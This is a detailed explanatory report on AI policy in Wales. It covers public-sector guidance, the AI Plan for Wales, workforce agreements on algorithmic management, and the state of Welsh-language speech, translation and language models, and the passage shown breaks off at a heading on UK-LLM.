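# AI policy in Wales: public services, work, the Welsh language and data centres

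## Who governs AI in Wales, and what are public bodies told to do?

Wales is a nation of about three million people within the United Kingdom, with its own parliament and government. The parliament, called the Senedd, makes laws for Wales, agrees Welsh taxes and holds the Welsh Government to account. The Welsh Government runs or funds most of the services people use day to day, including the NHS in Wales, schools and the 22 councils. These services use AI much as services elsewhere do, to read scans, transcribe meetings, draft text and answer routine enquiries. Wales has no AI law, but general laws on data, equality and language apply to AI as they do to any technology. Wales also has AI policies, advisory groups and guidance, most of them the work of the Labour government that left office in May 2026.

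### Devolved and reserved powers

The Government of Wales Act 2006 divides power by subject. Wales controls health, education, local government and planning, which are devolved powers. The UK Government and Parliament keep reserved powers over national security, telecommunications, data protection, intellectual property and the electricity grid, including connections to it. AI can involve both kinds of power. If a Welsh hospital buys software to read scans, for example, running the hospital is a devolved matter, but the software's handling of patient data falls under data protection law, which is reserved.

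*Generative AI* (Debus, 2024), a briefing for the Senedd's research service, concluded that it was unclear what a Welsh power to legislate on AI would look like. The briefing drew on work by Roberts and colleagues, who foresaw two kinds of dispute. The Senedd might pass an AI law that the UK Government challenges for straying into reserved matters. Or the UK Parliament might legislate on AI in health or schools without the Senedd's consent, contrary to the Sewel Convention, under which it does not normally do so.

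In the impact assessment for their AI plan, Labour ministers in the Welsh Government proposed no new legislation and noted that "AI policy is reserved to the UK government". They meant to steer AI through guidance, persuasion and some money instead. Their position on powers goes further than Debus's reading, which leaves open whether the Senedd could make rules for AI in, for example, Welsh classrooms.

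Those ministers have since left office. Plaid Cymru, which favours Welsh independence, formed a new government after the 2026 Senedd election, and its cabinet first met on 18 May (Price, 2026, *Plaid hails first 100 days in power*). Nearly all the guidance that public bodies now use predates this government.

### What CDPS asks of a public body

Most of the practical advice comes from the Centre for Digital Public Services (CDPS), an arm's-length body that the Welsh Government set up in 2020 to help other public bodies design and run digital services. CDPS provides advice and training but is not a regulator, and councils and health boards do not need its permission to buy AI tools. In spring 2026, other Welsh bodies were still referring their staff to its guidance.

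CDPS surveyed the public sector about AI in late 2023 and reported early the next year. Its Artificial Intelligence and Automation Steering Group has since published guidance on responsible use, which the Welsh Government (2025) recommends on its page about AI in the public sector. Pete Thomas, who leads on AI at CDPS, discussed the guidance's nine recommendations on *AI and Public Services*, a podcast from Audit Wales, which audits the devolved public sector. He called them practical steps that people can take straight away. The procedure is easiest to follow in CDPS's *Artificial intelligence*, a version adapted for schools that uses headteachers and governors as examples.

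Before adopting any tool, a school finds out what its staff and pupils already use. CDPS warns that this may be far more than expected, since people bring free chatbots and translation apps with them. The school lists these tools in a register with help from its data protection officer and its digital and safeguarding leads. A small panel with a mixture of views, including those of pupils, advises the leadership. For each proposed purchase, the school asks, "Do we need this tool now? or at all?" The panel considers the tool's educational benefit, how well it handles the Welsh language and Welsh context, its environmental impact, and whether something simpler would do the job. Thomas's example of a simpler option was robotic process automation, ordinary software that repeats fixed steps on a screen without using AI. He credited it with enormous time savings in Welsh organisations.

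Where personal data is involved, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects a data protection impact assessment. This is a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the tool will process, and of whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Dave Teague of the ICO said on the podcast that buyers of AI must also ask questions they have never had to ask a supplier, such as how the system learned and whether the data they put in stays within their own systems.

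During a pilot, the school keeps the scale small and sets the criteria for success in advance. Named people are responsible for the risk; for example, the headteacher may act as senior information risk owner. Staff can enter public information into free tools, provided someone checks the output. They can enter personal or sensitive information only into secure, approved tools, and must not enter pupils' personal data into any tool. They ask if they are unsure. The school also tells parents and pupils what it is using and why.

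Afterwards the panel judges the results before the tool is used more widely. Leaders keep the register current, an outside "critical friend" reviews the arrangements from time to time, and training is repeated periodically, as safeguarding training is. CDPS also asks public bodies to post their impact assessments, redacted if necessary, on a shared website so that the next buyer can build on them. Some have begun to do so. The schools version has less on failure, with no threshold for an acceptable error rate and no procedure for withdrawing a tool that performs poorly.

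Thomas wants public bodies to add AI to the work of their existing audit and risk committees, data protection officers and staff responsible for information risk, rather than create a new layer of bureaucracy. He illustrated the need with an invented story about a tired junior doctor who tries a skin cancer app on a couple of patients and wrongly sets a case aside. The hospital's chief executive doesn't know the app is in use, so nobody is accountable for it. Asked whether the Welsh public sector has the skills to govern AI, Thomas answered "yes and no". He said some organisations do it very well, but in others he meets people looking for shortcuts, who want to know the minimum they have to do.

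### The AI Plan for Wales

Labour's main statement of policy was the AI Plan for Wales. Rebecca Evans, then Cabinet Secretary for Economy, Energy and Planning, published it in November 2025, a week after the launch of an AI Growth Zone in north Wales, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out long-term plan to harness AI for public services* (2025). The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales* has four "pillars": economic growth, education, equitable delivery, and excellence and trust. Many of its actions begin with words like "encourage", "explore" and "promote". The firmer ones concern public services. In them the government undertook to:

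- write guidance for councils and arm's-length bodies on deploying AI;
- establish a baseline of AI activity across the public sector, and maintain an up-to-date register of systems in use;
- evaluate the AI note-taking tools that parts of the public sector already use;
- provide a shared platform for testing tools, beginning with one that helps to edit web pages;
- train public servants, and develop options for an "AI college" for them.

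Ministers promised to keep a register, which has attracted attention as a transparency measure, but they did not promise to publish it, set a date for it, or require councils or health boards to report to it. Under the plan, the government will also "require" AI in public services to be accountable and transparent, but the impact assessment rules out the new legislation that might give such a requirement force.

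Funding is the plan's other weak point. Some of the immediate actions are funded, and the rest depend on what the plan calls significant investment. The government acknowledged in its impact assessment that, without new money, spending on AI would mean taking funds from existing budgets. It also conceded that the plan itself would have no substantial direct impact. The public sector, charities, industry and universities were to supply the detail in their own implementation plans, with their own timelines and measures of progress. The plan's descriptions of success contain no numbers. One is that public and workforce trust in AI grows, but ministers set no target for this. The aim is sensible, since the Learned Society of Wales (2025) reported that only 14% of people in Wales think AI carries more benefits than risks.

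An Office for AI inside the Welsh Government leads and co-ordinates delivery. A Strategic AI Advisory Group offers what the plan calls independent advice. Its members serve unpaid and as individuals, and come from the Wales TUC, universities, the Tony Blair Institute and companies including Microsoft, Kainos, CGI and Admiral. The group's independence is limited because the Welsh Government's published terms of reference name the cabinet secretary as its chair, and still list Evans in that role. A separate leadership group brings together senior officials from councils, the NHS, housing associations and other public bodies to share practice, and a third group advises on AI in health and social care.

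The new Plaid Cymru government has continued some of the plan's work but is not known to have formally adopted, rewritten or withdrawn the plan. In September 2026 it agreed to give the AI company Cosine data, resources and expertise to improve the Welsh of Cosine's Lumen model, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (2026). The deal fits the plan's aims for the language, but Welsh governments were pursuing Welsh-language technology well before the plan, so it is weak evidence about whether the government will keep the rest. Until ministers say otherwise, the plan is most safely read as a record of what Labour intended, and its register, evaluation and college as promises the new government has not confirmed.

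### Three cases

The most fully documented AI tool in the Welsh Government is Dylun, an assistant for editing pages on the government's website. The Welsh Government's *Dylun* described the tool in July 2025, before it had gone into use. The document follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a UK format in which public bodies publish what an algorithmic tool does and how they oversee it. The motive for the tool was a shortage of content designers for all the content, which Joe acknowledged in *How Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) can help make online content easier*, a post from the government's Data Science Unit.

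An official pastes a draft into Dylun, which passes it to a large language model with an instruction to simplify the text and break it into sections. The official sees reading-grade scores for both versions and checks that no content is missing and the meaning hasn't changed. A separate pattern-matching step suggests corrections based on the government's style guide. A professional content designer then edits and approves the result. The team rejected a more automated design, with less input from designers, because of the risk to quality. It also chose to build its own tool rather than use an off-the-shelf one such as Microsoft Copilot, so that it could control the prompts and compare models.

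The team tested versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral, which are free to download but which newer models had already overtaken by the time the record was published. It judged them by readability score, by an automatic measure of whether the rewritten text keeps the original's meaning, and by human reading. It ran the same comparisons on drafts that human designers had edited, to see whether the tool was worth building. That is a good test, but the record contains no scores, only a promise to supply them as testing continues. The record also doesn't cover drafts in Welsh, which is a curious gap for a government that publishes in two languages. The plan's promise of a shared platform starting with "an AI enabled content design tool" presumably refers to Dylun.

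The second case, which is closer to patients, is a pilot of AI "scribes" in neurodevelopmental services for children. Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board, which covers part of the south Wales valleys, has worked on it with CDPS. Government Technology's *Plan to embed AI across Welsh public services* described the aim as cutting the administrative burden on clinical teams. A scribe of this kind transcribes a recorded conversation and turns the transcript into draft notes, which the clinician corrects and signs. The time saved depends on how long the corrections take, and any errors the clinician misses could make the notes unsafe. No evaluation of the pilot appears to be public, so there are no figures for hours saved, errors or families' opinions of it. According to the plan, social care in Wales already uses such tools "at scale". They were deployed before the evaluation that ministers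 promised, which was to inform future decisions about them.

Public Health Wales, the NHS body responsible for public health, has gone furthest in turning general advice into staff rules. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* (2026), which its leadership approved in February and published in April, applies to employees, board members, students, volunteers and contractors. The guidance approves three products: the enterprise version of Microsoft Copilot, a team version of ChatGPT on a controlled pilot, and Google Gemini within the NHS Wales cloud platform. Suppliers may not train their models on what staff type into these versions. Staff may not use free versions outside the NHS environment for work. Anyone who wants another product must submit a business case to AIDA, an internal approval body, pass a security and data protection review, and secure funding. AIDA keeps a register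 of the tools staff have requested and those it has approved.

The strictest rule bars staff from using generative AI for diagnosis, treatment planning, triage or advice to a particular patient without AIDA's prior approval, partly because software used this way can legally count as a medical device. Staff must also disclose any use of AI in material they publish externally, and whenever AI has materially shaped the wording or conclusions.

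Even so, the document has weaknesses. It requires approval for every tool, but also advises caution to anyone using an unapproved one. It was published in April 2026 but describes the ChatGPT pilot as due to finish in November 2025, and its next review is not due until 2029. Public Health Wales has published no information with it on how many staff use the tools, how many requests AIDA has refused, or whether anyone has broken the rules. Councils also have trouble keeping their policies up to date. Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025) includes Bard among its examples, although Google had dropped that name the year before.

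### What binds, and who checks

Staff must follow their employer's AI policy as they would any other workplace instruction. One such policy is the Welsh Government's *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), an internal security notice. It forbids staff to rely fully on a chatbot's output without manual review, and it requires deputy directors to confirm each year that their divisions have adopted the notice. It also lets staff register for ChatGPT with a government email address if they use a separate password. Public Health Wales later took a much stricter approach.

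Beyond the employer, the obligations on a Welsh public body differ a great deal in force.

| Rule | Force | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Binding | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Public sector equality duty | Binding | Equality and Human Rights Commission; the courts |
| Welsh-language standards | Binding on the bodies they name | Welsh Language Commissioner |
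| Medical device regulations | Binding where AI software qualifies as a device | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| CDPS recommendations | Advice | No outside body |
| ATRS | Voluntary for Welsh bodies | No outside body |

Data protection law is the main legal constraint on how public bodies use AI. It requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put individuals at high risk. As Teague explained it, the law's fairness principle also means that people can have an automated decision about them reviewed, with significant human involvement. The law covers many of the steps that CDPS recommends, so a body that ignored all of that advice would probably break the law. But it covers little besides personal data, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer about bin collections may not break any law.

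Equality law should fill part of the gap. Public bodies must have due regard to eliminating discrimination, and in Wales they have specific duties to assess the equality impact of what they do and to write equality into procurement. Since 2021 they must also consider whether their strategic decisions increase inequality between richer and poorer people. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can demand evidence that a body is complying with the equality duty, and can ask one that falls short to make a formal agreement to put things right. But Debus reported research for the commission in 2022 which found that no public body in Wales mentioned AI or digital matters in its published equality plan. The commission also found that councils often believed a data protection assessment had covered equality, when often it had not.

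The language standards require the bodies they cover to treat Welsh no less favourably than English in specified services, and they also apply to new technology such as public-facing chatbots. The Well-being of Future Generations Act adds a duty to consider the long term. Ministers emphasised this duty in the plan as what sets the Welsh approach apart, but it is so general that it is hard to judge any single purchase against it.

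The rest is advice, including the Workforce Partnership Council's guidance on AI at work, which government, employers and unions back. *Governance of AI in the Public Sector*, by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, describes compliance with ATRS as voluntary, though increasingly expected, and Thomas said only that Welsh bodies are recommended to follow it. The EU's AI Act does not bind Welsh public services either, though Labour planned to align with it "where appropriate".

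Audit Wales could do more than anyone to test whether bodies follow the advice, since it examines performance as well as accounts across the devolved public sector. The podcast is a discussion of good practice, not an audit. Audit Wales's recent work on NHS technology covers digital projects in general. The Auditor General, Catherine Mealing-Jones, briefed a Senedd committee on digital transformation in September 2026, and *Delivery is 'not matching ambition' in NHS digital transformation, says Audit Wales* (Groves, 2026) reported the finding that health bodies had clear ambitions but needed to deliver better. An AI tool that depends on the same records and systems will be affected by their problems.

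An auditor would first need to know which AI systems public bodies use. Thomas said on the podcast that CDPS was running a long and demanding survey of AI across Welsh public services, to establish a baseline and to show organisations what others were planning to buy or build. He said his team was "nagging everyone" to fill it in. The results do not appear to have been published, and there is still no public count of the AI systems that Welsh public bodies run.

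## What did government, employers and unions agree about AI at work?

Public bodies use software on their own staff as well as on the public. It may sift job applications, draw up rotas or record how long a care worker spends at each home. Algorithmic management means using software to recruit, schedule, direct, monitor or assess workers. Employment law is a reserved power, so the Senedd cannot legislate to give workers new rights over such software. Instead, the Welsh Government agreed guidance with public employers and trade unions.

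### The Workforce Partnership Council

The agreement came out of social partnership, the Welsh practice of government, employers and unions working out policy together. The Welsh Government's *Frequently Asked Questions in relation to the Social Partnership duty* (2025) distinguishes such formal partnerships from collective bargaining and ordinary consultation. The partners are supposed to share ownership of a problem and solve it jointly.

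Until 2025, the main forum for devolved public services was the Workforce Partnership Council (WPC). A Welsh minister chaired it, and its other members came from unions such as UNISON, GMB and PCS, and from employers including councils, the NHS and the fire service. By the Welsh Government's definition, an agreement needed the consent of government, unions and employers. But under the WPC's *Terms of reference*, each side kept its own decision-making structure, so the WPC could not order a council or health board to do anything.

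The WPC first made rules for digital work in 2021, when it revised its agreement *Partnership and Managing Change* (2021). An annex set out five Principles for Digitalisation:

- a voice for employees and a part in decisions;
- job changes that are flexible and secure;
- chances to progress and grow;
- protection of health, safety and well-being;
- respect for workers' rights.

The Wales TUC (TUC Cymru), the federation of Welsh trade unions, announced that workers were now "entitled to ask" their managers to agree to these standards, though managers could refuse.

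In November 2023 the WPC agreed to set up a working group on AI. Ruth Brady of the GMB union chaired it, and the three sides brought in outside experts, including Pete Thomas of CDPS and Philippa Collins, a law lecturer at the University of Bristol. The group first assessed the risks and benefits of AI, in an assessment reproduced in the Welsh Government's *Agenda item 3* (2024). The group expected AI to relieve staff of manual processes and make work more accessible to disabled colleagues, but worried about surveillance, biased decisions and staff losing skills they no longer practise. It also foresaw employers buying systems that don't perform as advertised, which would leave staff to devise elaborate workarounds.

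The group produced guidance on algorithmic management and a companion study of what workers know about AI. The WPC accepted both on 18 November 2024, according to the Welsh Government's minutes, *Workforce Partnership Council meeting* (2024).

### What workers knew about AI

The Wales TUC had already done its own research, speaking to 56 union officials, workplace representatives and unionised workers from 19 unions in seven focus groups and a briefing between July and November 2023. Williams reported in *A snapshot of workers in Wales’ understanding and experience of AI* that participants were well aware that AI was affecting their work or soon would. Most lacked detailed information about the particular systems they encountered, and they were frustrated at how little they could influence them.

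Focus groups can reveal problems but can't measure how common they are, and Williams gave no percentages. The research also provided little evidence about workplaces with few union members and did not investigate particular incidents. The Wales TUC still used it to recommend that the government and the WPC promote the guidance on involving workers and also monitor whether employers use it.

The Workforce Partnership Council's companion study was smaller still. Its researchers interviewed four public sector workers in August 2024 and collected written questionnaires from nine more by early September. They approached some of the 13 directly and found others through LinkedIn. The group included a teacher, a nurse practitioner, a digital lead and a digital consultant. The council acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative and probably skewed towards people interested in AI.

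All nine people who filled in the questionnaire had heard of machine learning and generative AI, but only three had heard of neural networks. Across the whole sample, ten of the 13 mentioned ChatGPT or generative AI when asked for examples of AI. Only one said outright that AI might create new opportunities at work. One said a whole team shared a single laptop, and another complained that IT staff and managers design new systems without the people who will use them. The sample of 13 volunteers is too small to measure later change against, although the WPC called the study a benchmark. The complaint about design is a more useful result. It matches what the Wales TUC heard, and the guidance tries to address it.

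### Scope and principles

The Welsh Government published the first edition of *Managing Technology that Manages People* in December 2024, on the WPC's behalf. It applies to any automated system that makes or supports decisions about managing staff in the devolved public sector, from a simple rota program to a machine-learning model that ranks job applicants.

The Workforce Partnership Council adopted five general principles. Employers and unions should work in social partnership throughout. People should oversee both the decision to use a system and its daily operation. Employers should follow the Welsh Government's definition of fair work, under which workers are fairly rewarded, heard, secure and able to progress. They should help staff at every level understand the technology, and they should commit to protecting and creating jobs and investing in the workforce.

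The commitment on jobs is vague, and the unions have interpreted it more strongly. In TUC Cymru's own version, *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector*, Williams wrote that employers should not introduce AI to cut staff numbers, and should retrain people whose tasks take less time. Neither sentence is in the text that employers agreed to.

The guidance uses two Welsh councils as examples. In Caerphilly, home-care workers carry devices that record their routes and timings, which has made schedules more accurate, and unions helped settle concerns about intrusive monitoring. In Neath Port Talbot, staff and IT contractors together automated some repetitive personnel work. There are no figures for either case, and both began before the guidance existed.

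### Buying shift software for a hospital

Sargeant (2024), then the minister responsible for social partnership, described three elements in the guidance: checks before a body buys or builds a system, responsible implementation, and evaluation afterwards. A hospital that wanted software to allocate nurses' shifts, for example, would check it before buying it, introduce it responsibly and then evaluate it.

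Before the hospital adopts shift software, managers and unions first audit the algorithmic systems it already has and list them in a register that all staff can read. Any system that nobody discussed with the unions goes through the same steps as a new one. Managers and unions then consider whether the hospital needs shift software at all, whether software suits the task, and whether the hospital's data, equipment and staff are ready. This involves the unions before the hospital chooses a supplier, while it is still easy to drop the idea.

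The two sides can also agree in advance on uses they will not allow. The 2024 edition suggests ruling out emotion recognition, biometric surveillance, automation of any part of a disciplinary process, and systems that predict whether workers will enforce their legal rights. In the hospital, they might agree that the software will never start disciplinary action against a nurse who often turns down extra shifts.

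The WPC recommends the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for disclosure. Managers would explain how the software works, what problem it should solve, why they chose it, how it fits into their decisions, who is responsible for it and what the risk assessments found. They would consult the unions while drafting this record. A supplier may refuse to reveal how its product works. The WPC recognises commercial secrecy as a risk, but suggests only that managers pass on union representatives' questions or put the representatives in touch with the supplier.

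Managers and unions also assess the effects on data protection and equality, and the risks of the algorithm. They might find, for example, that the software gives fewer hours to nurses with children. They consider whether it would make work more intense or override the judgement of experienced staff. Under the 2024 edition, the hospital goes ahead only if both sides find the remaining risks acceptable. This is the agreement's strongest term because it comes close to giving the unions a veto.

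During implementation, a named senior manager takes responsibility for the software, with enough training to interpret its output and the power to overrule it or shut it down safely. In the 2025 edition, any manager who uses a system should be able to ignore it or turn it off. For example, a ward manager could reject a rota that left a night shift without experienced nurses.

A person must also take an active part in decisions that significantly affect an individual. Neither edition defines "significant", but one unwelcome night shift probably wouldn't qualify, while months of them might. A nurse can ask for a review of an automated decision. The hospital and unions may also agree on extra rights, such as a personal explanation before a significant decision takes effect.

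**Evaluation.** Managers and unions review whether the software achieves its purpose, how it has changed working conditions, whether the safeguards work, and whether audits have found bias. Union representatives have periodic access to the system, including individual decisions. If the hospital cannot control the risks, it should be willing to pause or stop using the software. The WPC did not specify how often these reviews should happen or what error rate should lead the hospital to stop using the software.

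### The 2025 edition

When the Workforce Partnership Council approved the guidance, Darron Dupre of UNISON asked for a version that people at all levels could understand. The council's *Managing technology that manages people* (2025) is much shorter and plainer, but shortening the guidance also changed its substance.

| Subject | December 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable uses | List of examples | No list |
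| First audit | Algorithmic management systems, with a register open to all staff | All technology, with no promise of an open register |
| Remaining risks | Both sides must find them acceptable before adoption | Both sides assess and address them together |
| Impact assessments | Encouraged | Expected |
| Time and funding for union representatives | Employers consider it | Employers should provide it |
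| Updates to a system | Employers consult unions as soon as possible | Employers follow the general principles |

The new, shorter edition gave unions better terms on impact assessments, time and funding, but dropped the near-veto and the list of unacceptable uses. The WPC described it as based on the more detailed guidance, which it did not withdraw. A union can therefore still cite the stronger terms, though a manager who reads only the short edition won't know about them.

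### Is anyone obliged to follow it?

Both editions state that all devolved public bodies "should" follow the guidance, because the WPC agreed it. TUC Cymru tells unions and public bodies that they have "a mandate to adapt and adopt" it, and notes that representatives of the NHS Confederation and the Welsh Local Government Association approved it. A local union can therefore point out that the employers' national bodies support the guidance, but it still has to persuade its employer to adopt it.

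The 2024 edition went further, telling public bodies that they have "a legal duty to operate in social partnership with their unions", including over the management of staff, and that failures can be reported to the Social Partnership Council, a statutory body chaired by the First Minister. This overstates the law. Under section 16 of the *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023*, in force since April 2024, a listed public body must seek "consensus or compromise" with its recognised unions only on the well-being objectives it sets under the Well-being of Future Generations Act and on "decisions of a strategic nature" about how to meet them. Even then, the duty applies only "in so far as is reasonable".

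Where the duty applies, the body must consult unions at a formative stage and give them enough information and time to respond. A health board's decision to reorganise its whole workforce around AI might well count as strategic, but a single hospital's purchase of rota software probably would not. The Act does not mention AI or algorithmic management. The 2025 edition no longer claims there is a general legal duty and describes social partnership only as in line with the Act.

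Enforcement is light too. Each body must publish an annual report on how it met the duty, and must either agree the report with its unions or explain why it could not. A union that objected to a strategic decision about AI could therefore withhold its agreement, and the employer would have to explain publicly why the report was not agreed. The Social Partnership Council discusses the reports, but this part of the Act contains no penalty. Ministers can issue guidance that bodies must take into account, but the Welsh Government ruled out prescriptive guidance because it regards social partnership as a way of behaving.

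### Looking for a first volunteer

The working group wanted a public body to pilot the guidance, but finding one has been hard. In November 2025 the WPC was replaced by a new Public Sector Future Workforce Forum, which also brings together government, employers and unions. According to the Welsh Government's minutes of the forum's first session, *Public Sector Future Workforce Forum meeting*, the chair reported that the search had failed despite webinars and wide publicity, and asked whether to close the matter. Members wanted to keep trying. Reg Kilpatrick, a Welsh Government official, questioned whether the guidance would still be timely, given how fast AI is changing.

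By February 2026 the forum had received no expressions of interest, according to the Welsh Government's *Agenda Item 5*. Minutes published by the Welsh Government show the first sign of interest in May or June, when unions told the forum that "a couple of local authorities" might be willing. At the same meeting, TUC Cymru reported that the new First Minister had committed to social partnership in a speech to its congress. That commitment is encouraging for social partnership, but it is not a decision about the AI guidance, which remains on the forum's website with the WPC's other agreements.

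Some employers may be following the guidance without volunteering for a pilot. But nobody has published an example of a body using it to choose, change or reject a system, and the WPC said only that it "may" evaluate how well employers were implementing it. No dispute over the guidance has become public either. Unions and employers have both publicly praised it, and TUC Cymru has called for more workplaces to adopt its principles. The lack of volunteers is stronger evidence than the praise, because a pilot would have taken staff time and exposed an employer's existing systems to scrutiny.

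### Generative AI

The 2024 edition does not explicitly cover staff's own use of generative AI, such as a social worker drafting a report with a chatbot. The WPC said it might issue guidance on this later, and that employers should follow the five Principles for Digitalisation in the meantime. It never issued that guidance, and the forum that succeeded it has not taken up the task. In February 2026 the forum chose violence at work and equalities as its two subjects, according to the Welsh Government.

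Employers have set their own rules to fill the gap, with help from CDPS's general advice. Public Health Wales has detailed staff rules. Local Government Lawyer's *Council adopts AI policy to ensure "ethical, secure, and compliant” use* reports that Carmarthenshire County Council has adopted a policy meant to keep the use of tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot "ethical, secure, and compliant". Staff in different Welsh public bodies can therefore face different rules for the same chatbot. There is no national agreement on how far their unions should help to write those rules.

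## How well does AI work in Welsh, and who is improving it?

Public bodies in Wales serve people in Welsh and English, so they need chatbots and transcription tools that work in both. AI now handles Welsh (Cymraeg) well enough for officials to use it on meeting minutes and press interviews, provided someone checks the result. The Language Technologies Unit at Bangor University, in north-west Wales, does much of the specialist work. The unit builds on models from American and Chinese companies, and companies train their own models on Welsh-language data that the unit collects with public money.

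### Why Welsh is difficult

AI systems learn a language from examples, and there are far fewer in Welsh than in English. The 2021 census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers. Household surveys suggest more, and Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) put the number at about 850,000. Nearly all of them also speak English and do much of their writing in it.

Recorded speech with accurate transcripts is scarcer than text, and collecting it automatically can introduce serious errors. When OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, its researchers thought they had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech paired with English translations. Most of it was English speech that software had mislabelled as Welsh, and Whisper translated Welsh much worse than they had expected.

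Welsh speakers also mix English words and phrases into conversation. A speech recogniser built only for Welsh may spell an English phrase as if it were Welsh. The Welsh Government's *Technology to help people use more Cymraeg* (2025) promises speech tools that can follow ordinary conversation, with "a bit of Saesneg" (English) mixed into the Welsh or the other way round.

Welsh also has initial mutations, which change the first consonant of a word depending on the words around it. "Cath" means cat, but "my cat" is "fy nghath", "your cat" is "dy gath" and "her cat" is "ei chath". "His cat" is "ei gath", so only the consonant shows whether the cat is his or hers. A model has to learn that all these spellings belong to one noun, even though some of them are rare in its training data.

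### The policy

The Welsh Government's 2017 language strategy, Cymraeg 2050, has two main targets: to reach a million Welsh speakers by 2050, and to double the share of people who speak Welsh every day from 10% to 20%. Technology is mainly relevant to the second target, because it can give people who already speak Welsh more chances to use it.

The Welsh Language Technology Action Plan followed in 2018. It aimed to let people use Welsh with computers in many contexts, by voice, keyboard or other means, according to Knowledge Hub's *Welsh Language Technology Action Plan* (2024). The plan covered speech technology, computer-assisted translation and conversational AI. It paid for Lleisiwr, which makes synthetic Welsh voices for people who are losing their own. The government also worked with Microsoft on a feature that lets participants in Teams video meetings listen to a human interpreter.

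Ministers published a final report on the plan in February 2024 and asked the public what should come next. In January 2025 Mark Drakeford, then the minister responsible for the language, announced three priorities to replace the plan: using technology to increase daily use of Welsh, making sure everyone can access Welsh-language technology, and improving Welsh AI and speech technology, partly by sharing data.

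The Plaid Cymru government has kept all three, and the Welsh Government's regularly updated page *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) still lists them as current. Anna Brychan, the minister for education and the Welsh language, told the Senedd in July 2026 that she was writing to big technology companies about next steps, including AI. The government is also replacing the wider strategy. On 1 December 2026 it opened a consultation, until 23 February, on a draft that aims for at least a million Welsh speakers. The Welsh Government's announcement, *Miliwn a Mwy* ("A Million and More"), mentions using Welsh online but does not mention AI.

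### Speech

Bangor's unit builds its speech recognisers by further training large multilingual models on transcribed Welsh recordings. Many of the recordings come from Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's clips. People speak more clearly when reading aloud than in conversation, so a recogniser trained only on such clips is likely to do worse in a real meeting.

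The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words it replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I), then divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "Mae ei chath yn cysgu yn y gegin" (her cat is sleeping in the kitchen), and the software writes "Mae ei gath yn cysgu yn gegin". It has replaced "chath" and dropped "y". The correct sentence has eight words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 25%. The two mistakes count equally, although the first changes "her cat" to "his cat" and the second barely affects the meaning. Informal spelling can distort the score too. "Dw i" and "dwi" both mean "I am", but writing one where the tester expected the other counts as two errors.

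Bangor makes a free transcription tool, Trawsgrifiwr ("transcriber"), and a Welsh voice assistant, Macsen. The Welsh Government's press office uses Trawsgrifiwr to transcribe ministers' Welsh-language interviews. A person checks the transcripts before the office translates them for colleagues. Microsoft Teams can now transcribe Welsh and English in the same meeting, which Brychan described as a world first. An employee of the Welsh Language Commissioner's office told the Welsh Government that they upload these transcripts to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to draft minutes, with "very impressive" results. Both users' accounts come from a page that promotes the tools, and neither gives an error count. Mistakes in a Teams transcript can also carry over into Copilot's minutes, where they are harder to spot.

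Speech synthesis turns text into speech. Bangor developed Lleisiwr, a service for people at risk of losing their voice to motor neurone disease or throat cancer. They record themselves while they still can, and the service builds a Welsh voice from the recordings. The Royal National Institute of Blind People and the software company IVONA made two other voices, Geraint and Gwyneth, with government funding. Pupils and teachers can now download them from Hwb, the Welsh schools platform, for use with screen readers. These voices serve the second priority, access for everyone, and can be valuable even if they sound a little artificial.

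### Translation

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Wales has more of these than most places with a small language, because its public bodies employ professional translators and publish a great deal in both Welsh and English. Bangor gathers this material in a project called Iriaith. The Welsh Government's summary of work in 2024–25, *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that Bangor published more than 440,000 pairs of Welsh and English segments that year under an open licence. Its summary for 2025–26 (2026) records nearly half a million more, along with new translation models.

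Bangor's collections include Senedd proceedings and legislation, which are accurate but formal. A model trained on them will get plenty of sentences about budgets but very few in which a patient describes a pain or a teenager complains about a bus. More text of the same kind won't fix that, so the number of sentence pairs is a poor guide to how well a model will translate a conversation in a clinic.

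### Language models

General chatbots learn some Welsh from text on the web. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and it answered 85.5% correctly in English and 77.5% in Welsh. OpenAI had used software to translate the questions, so bad translations may account for part of the gap. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the test showed that GPT-4 could understand Welsh but didn't check whether it could write it well. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4.

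Most teams adapt an existing model to Welsh, because there isn't enough Welsh text to train one from scratch. Bangor University produced a Welsh version of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024–25 and released further models the next year. Cardiff University has concentrated on smaller resources, including one for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The Welsh Government reported that Cardiff's model agreed with human markers about 80% of the time "within a single scoring level", which is a lenient test because scores one level apart count as agreement.

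Companies have begun to do the same. In April 2026 the AI company Locai Labs released a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It uses 12 billion of them at a time. Locai Labs' *Jupiter N 120B* (2026) describes how the company added Welsh to a model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, using Bangor's Senedd and legislation texts and a set of instructions and answers translated by another language model.

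Locai added Welsh using a technique called LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains two thin grids of numbers beside each large one. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, Locai's setting would mean training about 131,000 new numbers instead of the original 16.8 million. The company also mixed in older kinds of training material so that the model wouldn't lose existing skills as it learned Welsh. The method makes Welsh cheap to add, which helps because few companies would pay much to support the language.

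### UK-LLM

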